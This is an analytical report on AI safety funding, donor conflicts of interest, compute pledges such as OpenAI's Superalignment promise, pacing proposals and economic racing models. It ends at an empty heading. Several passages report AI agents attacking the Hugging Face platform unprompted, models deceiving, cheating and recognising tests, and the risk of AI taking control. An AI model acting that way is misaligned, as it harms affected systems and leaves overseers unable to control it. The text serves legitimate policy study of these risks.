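More money won't help much if nobody suitable is available to spend it. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Its staff wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

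Funders are short of experienced people themselves. Favaloro said that difficulty hiring people who could evaluate proposals had held back Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking. *FAR.AI Grant Program*, which distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy, accepted only researchers nominated by established experts because it couldn't evaluate more applicants. Requiring nominations protects quality but favours people who already know someone in the field.

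Coefficient has responded partly by simplifying its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions save scarce staff time and let good teams start sooner, but they also give sceptical colleagues fewer chances to notice a weak plan.

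The best reply to the talent argument is that the supply of researchers depends partly on money. Funders can pay higher salaries, buy compute and attract experts from other fields, as Tsimerman's institute is meant to do. The hundreds of applications to the Alignment Project also suggest that many people are willing to do the work, though UK AISI shortlisted only about one in eight, so most of the rest probably weren't ready. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle.

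However, raising salaries can be an expensive way to expand a field. Suppose 100 researchers earn $300,000 each, and funders raise everyone's pay to $450,000. If this attracts ten more people, funders spend an extra $15 million on existing staff and $4.5 million on the newcomers, or $1.95 million for each additional researcher. This could still be worthwhile if the newcomers would otherwise have done capability research, because each move would slow that research as well as help safety. It is much harder to justify if they come from another safety group. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and Coefficient's grant to Resolution supports several people who left one.

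Training takes longer, but it adds people to the field instead of moving them around. Coefficient argues that money received now is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. On this view, a shortage of researchers is a reason to spend early on building the field, even if the first grants look inefficient.

### Money that depends on AI companies

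Much of the money for AI safety comes from technology fortunes, and a growing part of it depends on the success of the companies whose products safety researchers study. Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than the couple's foundation (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). The couple therefore still supplied roughly four-fifths of the total.

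Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could greatly increase such giving. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees also plan to donate, and the company matches their gifts with shares. But many of them can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, and their donations may go to global health, animal welfare or other causes.

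Two months earlier, Berger had discussed an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would lead to about $40 billion of giving a year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The estimate assumes that donors spend a tenth of $370 billion in new charitable assets each year. If only 1 percent of that giving went to AI safety, it would exceed what Coefficient committed to the field in 2025.

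Critics see two dangers in relying on this money, one of which is that it could disappear. In 2022, a fund created by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave between $19 million and $32 million to AI safety in about six months, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. If Anthropic's valuation halved, the founders' promise would be worth $56 billion instead of $112 billion, though a fall in AI shares wouldn't cancel money already paid.

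Relying on AI shares has some advantages for a safety funder. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise and bring in more money when the risks are greatest. If progress stalls, there will be less money but also less need for it. However, the shares could also fall for other reasons, such as a serious accident or an expensive legal defeat, and outside scrutiny would then be needed as much as ever. Donors could reduce this risk by selling their shares once they are allowed to and putting the proceeds into ordinary investments, but they would give up any later gains.

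The more serious worry is a conflict of interest. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which relies heavily on funding from Coefficient, to help investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. A donor with a large holding in an AI company may hesitate to support research that could delay its products or strengthen the case for strict regulation. Even if donors don't interfere, researchers may avoid subjects they think will displease them.

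Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they haven't disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, and it presumably still has more resources when Anthropic's value rises. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between the companies. He also defends charitable funding by arguing that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. The conflict is clearer at the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI and has put one of the company's co-founders in charge of its AI resilience work.

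Some wealthy technology donors support restrictions on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. A broader mix of funders would protect researchers better than one donor's good intentions, because a researcher who offends one funder could turn to another. Governments are an alternative source, though their programmes can also include industry money. Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI all contributed to the UK's Alignment Project. For research that might embarrass a particular company, the most practical safeguard is probably a grant paid in cash several years in advance, because a fall in that company's shares or a donor's change of mind could not easily stop the work.

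## Reserving computing power for safety research

Even a large grant buys little compute by the standards of a frontier developer. Researchers who want to study the most capable models, or to run thousands of AI agents on alignment problems, depend on what AI companies choose to give them. Some people have therefore asked these companies to reserve a fixed share of their compute for research on safety methods. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, and people familiar with the work say the company didn't keep it.

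### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was setting up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked with Christiano on learning from human preferences. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, to be used over the four years. The team expected to need a lot of compute because it planned to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research and then run it on a very large scale.

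The promise was less precise than it looked. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it makes such a pledge and doubles the number every year. Over four years, it has 1.5 million chip-years of computing power (100,000 + 200,000 + 400,000 + 800,000). If the safety team gets a fifth of the original chips for all four years, it receives 80,000 chip-years, about 5 percent of the total. If the company owes only a fifth of one year's use of the original chips, the team receives 20,000 chip-years, about 1 percent. Someone who remembered only the 20 percent figure might have expected 300,000 chip-years.

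Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. People at OpenAI were also unsure whether the company had promised 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

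OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. When US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company said it stood by it, and that the 20 percent had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. This is a much looser promise than the 2023 announcement, which was about research on one unsolved problem. Safety efforts across a company can include monitoring its products and running tests it needs before a release.

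Most of the evidence that OpenAI broke its promise comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been unhappy with the company. But Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing figures. It gave no breakdown with its reply to the senators, so outsiders couldn't check either version of the pledge.

### A third of research budgets

The same month that OpenAI's team ended, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, so that this spending would be comparable to spending on capability. They listed oversight, robustness, interpretability and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities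 among the neglected problems, and cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety.

The paper contains no calculation to show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The figure is better read as a judgement that safety should be taken roughly as seriously as capability. It also refers to money, so a company could spend a third of its budget on safety, much of it on salaries, while giving safety research much less than a third of its compute.

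In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in roughly one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one company, uses that company's own definition of safety work and may not describe a typical week. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on pacing.

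Anthropic chose to report compute partly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Auditors can count chips and the hours they run much more easily than they can judge how much of a researcher's time goes to safety.

### How companies would disclose and move their compute

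The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its AI forecasts and scenarios, has turned this into a detailed proposal. The proposal began in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the government could require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else.

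Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety work, so auditors wouldn't need to decide which projects were really about safety. A company could still use its reserved 25 percent for capability research, but it would be giving the results to its competitors. But some safety results are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way of getting around a model's safeguards, so the rule would need exceptions and somebody to rule on them.

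The version published in November relies on classification instead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company take these steps:

1. It logs every job that runs on its chips, with the number of hours, the type of chip, the person responsible and the model and data involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability research and other uses, with AI systems and people sharing the work.
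3. It publishes the resulting split.
4. An independent auditor verifies the split.
5. The company moves compute away from capability research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), on the original *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* site, imagine a report every two weeks. Each report would estimate its own error and describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had not classified as capability research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, and the descriptions made this clear, the report would reveal at least one such project about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The method would be less likely to catch smaller errors. If the share were a hundredth, the figure would be only 26 percent.

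Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These numbers are examples, not measurements of any company. The table leaves out a small amount of customer traffic that also feeds into training. With that included, capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent.

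Other research makes up about 6 percent of all research compute in the first column, close to what Anthropic reported for safety work. It makes up 37 percent in the second column, just over the share that Bengio and his co-authors wanted for safety. But not all of this research would be about safety, and most of the compute that capability research loses goes to customers, who gain 32 percentage points while other research gains 7. The proposal would mainly slow capability research, with more safety research as a second benefit. Customers would lose no compute to safety research, though they can in Gan's model.

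The shortage of experienced people could limit what safety researchers achieve with nearly three times the compute, unless AI agents do much of the work, as OpenAI's team planned in 2023. People would still have to catch the agents' mistakes.

### How long a delay this would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period when AI systems improve AI so quickly that capability rises sharply. The cap is stricter than the split at their imaginary company above, so the estimate doesn't apply to that company. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as an international agreement.

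*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains why the cap applies to research as well as to the training of new models. If a company only postpones training, its researchers keep finding better algorithms and save them up. Capability may then jump when training resumes, and in the meantime somebody could steal the unused discoveries. Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing requires verified disclosure, since a company could otherwise get around a limit by using compute that auditors didn't know about.

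The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would make the change conditional. It proposes setting thresholds for severe risk from automated AI research. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff into serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. Companies give up nothing if the danger never appears. But the proposal works only if somebody can recognise the threshold in time, which Larsen and Dean's cap doesn't require.

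### Why Amodei thinks extra time is now useful

Dario Amodei is the industry's most prominent supporter of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the Internet within 6 to 12 months.

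Amodei thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in these ways, so he thinks researchers could learn an enormous amount from them. He believes the risk would fall greatly if pacing AI development gave developers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment research.

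Researchers could have learned little from small models about how debate works in practice, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise tests, or the damage that training on insecure code can do. This supports Amodei's view that some safety research needs capable models.

But time in 2023 still had some value for safety. Mathematical work such as the theory of debate needs no frontier model. Companies could have used the time to improve their security, governments could have written laws, and universities could have trained some of the researchers whom funders now can't find. OpenAI's own team found a way to do experiments without superintelligent models. In work published in December 2023, it had a model of about GPT-2's ability supervise GPT-4, to imitate people supervising an AI system smarter than themselves. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better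 than its supervisor.

A company could also use the argument to postpone pacing indefinitely, because the next model will always be more informative than the current one, at least until it is too dangerous to study. Anyone who accepts Amodei's reasoning therefore needs to explain why companies should slow down now rather than one generation later. His answer is that today's models already show the important failures and that dangerous models may be only months away. If both are true, researchers have a good deal to study and little to gain from waiting for more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that safety researchers can study models that others have built, so the argument gives researchers a reason to want access to frontier models, but not to help build the next ones.

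Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing unilaterally. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competitors can't legally coordinate on everything. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

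### The November essay and its critics

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The other two principles are a limit on how quickly AI systems can improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the first of these, he suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first and the benefits are so large.

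Anthropic has taken some steps by itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the CEO's essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work. This would affect safety research more directly than the delay.

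The AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's essay but disagrees with him about how much time people need. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so it would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

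His group also used its forecasting model to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve:

| Measure | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a six-week delay can shrink a company's commercial lead while barely slowing the technology. The company's researchers keep working during the delay, and its rivals keep training.

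All these figures are medians from one group's model, and they are very uncertain. The model assumes that AI systems will greatly speed up AI research, which makes access to the newest system especially valuable. Someone who expects bottlenecks elsewhere, such as in the time experiments take, would estimate different delays.

The two sides also disagree about which policy to use. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under pressure to let development continue, so they could end up approving companies that carry on as before. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff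 and braking only near the edge. A compute cap takes effect earlier, but it also slows companies when there is no particular danger.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger would rather restrict how companies use new models internally than reallocate compute. According to a response, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period before internal use has longer-lasting effects. The AI Futures Project considers caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and thinks a combination would be best.

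### Telling safety from capability

A company that must limit its capability research has a reason to label that research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say that the line between capability research and other work is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still slows progress when companies reframe their projects to fit it. When in doubt, they would count work as capability research, though they would mostly ignore jobs that use little compute. Larsen and Dean similarly count work as capability research if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety.

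This rule is sensible for slowing AI down, but it could set back safety methods. RLHF would almost certainly have counted as capability research, because it made GPT-3 much more useful. A company under a tight cap might then drop safety training that improves its products, or at least make it compete for chips with the next model. The rule would favour interpretability, evaluation and other work that does little to advance capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. Whether that is good depends on how much safety comes from methods that also make models more useful.

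Misclassification remains a weakness even with honest companies. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent for capability research, or 40 percent more than it should. That might be acceptable for a first attempt, since it would still be far below the 64 percent in the illustration, but it would be less acceptable in a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

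### Whether rivals would catch up

If one company alone moves compute away from capability research, it may simply lose its place to a competitor. A law could solve this among American companies by limiting all of them. Verified disclosure might also help before then, because each company could see whether the others were slowing down.

Amodei estimates that American companies' models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year delay could erase the lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that months are the wrong measure of the lead. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems do more of the research, compute increasingly determines how many researchers a country effectively has and how many experiments they can run. It also determines how many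 AI workers the country can use in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

As a rough calculation, suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and that Chinese companies use 64 percent of their compute for capability research while American companies cut their share to 19 percent. American companies would still have 1.71 units for capability research, about 2.7 times the 0.64 units Chinese companies would have. But Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. If four American companies shared the 1.71 units equally, each would have 0.43, about a third less than a single Chinese project.

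Parrack's argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips from China, another objection the article addresses. The advantage is more useful for a short slowdown than for a long one, which would give China more time to build or buy chips. Forethought's reply therefore supports Amodei's year or two better than the many years Lifland wants. This fits Lifland's own view that a long slowdown needs China's agreement. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal.

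### Who should decide the pace

OpenAI's experience is a good reason not to let companies set their own targets. OpenAI made the promise, interpreted it, controlled the chips and held the only records. Anthropic's six-week delay raises similar doubts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training a model and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Another thought the public statement would be hard to fake because an employee would probably expose it. Outside evaluators could now check, but a public record of how Anthropic used its compute before and during the delay would settle the question better.

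ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year before, despite Amodei's appeals. He may still be sincere, since a company can want a limit on everybody and refuse to fall behind while there isn't one. But a funder or a government shouldn't count on the appeal alone to change what the company does.

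Amodei argues that a leading company with good safety practices pushes the others to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic also encourages the others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. If he is right, matching those standards wouldn't make the other companies safe.

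Amodei asks for legislation, and he wants states to be free to go further than any federal law in most areas. But the public debate hasn't settled what such a law should require. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless somebody works out a better one first. Disclosure is the easiest place to start because it doesn't require agreement on the right pace. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that California already requires of large developers, then move them to financial reports or other documents where a false statement has serious legal consequences.

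## Economic models of dividing resources between safety and capability

Proposals to cap capability research assume that competing companies would otherwise devote too few resources to safety. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models to work out when competition has this effect and how a company or government should divide its resources. The models leave out most of what happens inside real companies, but they make clear which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

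### Why rivals may spend too little on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the system works, the winning team gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

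Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

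s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers it to 60 percent.

A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. Funders could do this by supporting safety methods that barely reduce performance.

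If the two teams in the example above know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This doesn't necessarily count against making companies disclose their progress, because each team in this model chooses only once and so can't use the information to make an agreement or check that others are keeping it. In a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms adjust their speed as they go, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, according to Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

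Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea of a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks when they were losing. A rival's choice in the previous round also predicted a player's next choice much better than the player's own previous choice did.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

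A firm might race to build AGI even when it expects a loss from winning, because it would suffer from a catastrophe whoever caused it. Suppose winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe costs it 20, and AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A firm that lets a rival win can expect −0.4 × 20, or −8. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), his university's policy school, that companies may support regulation for a similar reason, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

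In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. The extra resources make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they have room to work on both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A firm that can convincingly promise to move cautiously may get its rivals to slow down too, and a careful public project can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about very dangerous races, since in their model a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint.

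### Risk compensation

A good safety method may lower risk by less than its inventors expect. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and developers with better safety methods may build more capable systems or release them sooner. Economists call this risk compensation. Gan reports that Anthropic has told investors it sometimes delays releases so that its safety measures keep up with its models' capabilities. If its safety methods improve, such a company will use part of the improvement to release models earlier.

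Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a model that makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while α and β measure how quickly their results improve with compute. A high θ means more capable systems are much harder to make safe. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, but a disaster hurts everyone.

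Jensen and colleagues studied the price of compute, but their equations also show how developers would respond to a better safety method, which raises A. Suppose two identical developers have α and β of 0.5 and a θ of 1.5, and each would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning. The price of compute is 1, measured against the same prize. Each developer starts with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a new method doubles A and neither developer changes its behaviour, this chance falls to 2.6 percent. But if both adjust to the method and to each other, they use about 27 percent less compute for safety and 27 percent more for performance, and the chance falls only to 3.6 percent. Risk compensation therefore undoes about two-fifths of the improvement.

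Compensation can be weaker or stronger than this. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a related model to explain how deployed systems could be just as risky several years after an alignment breakthrough as they were before it. Compensation is weaker when companies already get as much performance as current technology allows, because they can't easily trade the extra safety for more performance.

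*AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety measures could do harm. Chalk helps a climber get higher, which makes her fall worse if she is going to fall anyway. In the same way, a safety method might postpone the first serious failure until AI systems are powerful enough to make it catastrophic. The argument depends heavily on the failure being unavoidable. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a later one 100. A method that only postpones the failure raises the harm from 10 units to 100, but one that also cuts the probability of failure below 10 percent brings the expected harm below 10 units.

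Some safety research is useful even if developers compensate fully for it by taking more risks. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that much technical work helps people agree on how large the risks are. This makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead while everyone else holds back. Funders who worry about risk compensation therefore have a reason to favour evaluation over methods that mainly make release easier.

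Jensen and colleagues' own results show that lowering the price of compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β. In the example above, doubling both kinds of compute would multiply the odds of safety by 0.84, because the added difficulty of making systems safe would outweigh the extra safety work.

A funder could instead subsidise only one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, since rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A moderate subsidy may do harm even if it goes to a somewhat more careful developer, because its rivals may neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many cases but didn't prove them. The results apply to compute that a developer can use for any purpose. Compute reserved for safety should work better, although a company could respond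 by moving some of its safety compute to capability research.

### Three uses of compute

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* mostly sets competition aside and examines where extra compute for safety should come from. It models a single company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts. This period lasts 18 months if the company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

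Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during this period at the pace

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where x is the share of compute in capability research and K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold because better models are better at research. The elasticity, ε, determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent.

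Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%))

where s is the safety share and σ is 0.086. Half of the learning at the baseline share therefore needs no dedicated compute. It could come, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Tripling the safety share from 5 to 15 percent makes knowledge grow about 37 percent faster.

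Suppose the company moves ten points of its compute to safety. The two possible sources have these effects:

| Source of the ten points | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Pace at a given capability and date | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% | 18 months |
| Capability research | 40% | 15% | 45% | 89% | 19.3 months |
| Customers | 50% | 15% | 35% | 100% | 18 months |

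The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. State hazard accumulates with every month that a system of a given capability exists, because the system has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system, and depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

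The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving H would reduce the probability to 50 percent.

Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is larger. The next point of compute for safety reduces hazard 25 percent more when taken from capability research than from customers.

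### Who should give up the compute

Taking compute from customers makes their service worse during the takeoff. Taking it from capability research instead makes them wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff, when the company no longer needs compute for that research and may be able to use it to serve them.

Gan finds that the better source depends mainly on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95 percent at the end of the takeoff. They would then lose a lot from delay, so they should give up the compute for safety. If their share would stay at 45 percent, they would lose little from delay, and capability research should contribute too. The answer changes at a customer share of 63.5 percent.

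This threshold is based on letting customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, a company can raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking all the extra compute from customers, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers the probability to 51 percent without delaying capability. Safety then gets more than a third of all compute at first, and its share falls back to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects people for the rest of the takeoff, and customers lose less early on because the models they give up are weaker.

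Also allowing cuts to capability research would lower the probability by less than another percentage point. But as the budget grows, customers have less compute left, and each further cut hurts them more. Once the budget passes about 30 percent, taking compute from capability research loses less value than taking more from customers, even if customers could use all the compute it would free.

The starting division of compute also matters. If a company already puts more than about 64 percent of its compute into capability research, cutting that research causes little delay, so the next unit of safety compute should come from there regardless of how much compute customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan therefore recommends slowing capability research, but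 the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, which weakens the case for the recommendation.

The threshold depends just as much on how customers value the service. Gan assumes that a customer with four times as much service gets twice the value. If the customer got only 1.4 times the value, the threshold would be above 100 percent and capability research should always contribute. If the customer got 2.8 times the value, the threshold would fall to 43 percent, and customers should give up the compute even if they could never use more than 45 percent. These valuations are choices, and Gan doesn't present them as measurements.

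### What the percentages assume

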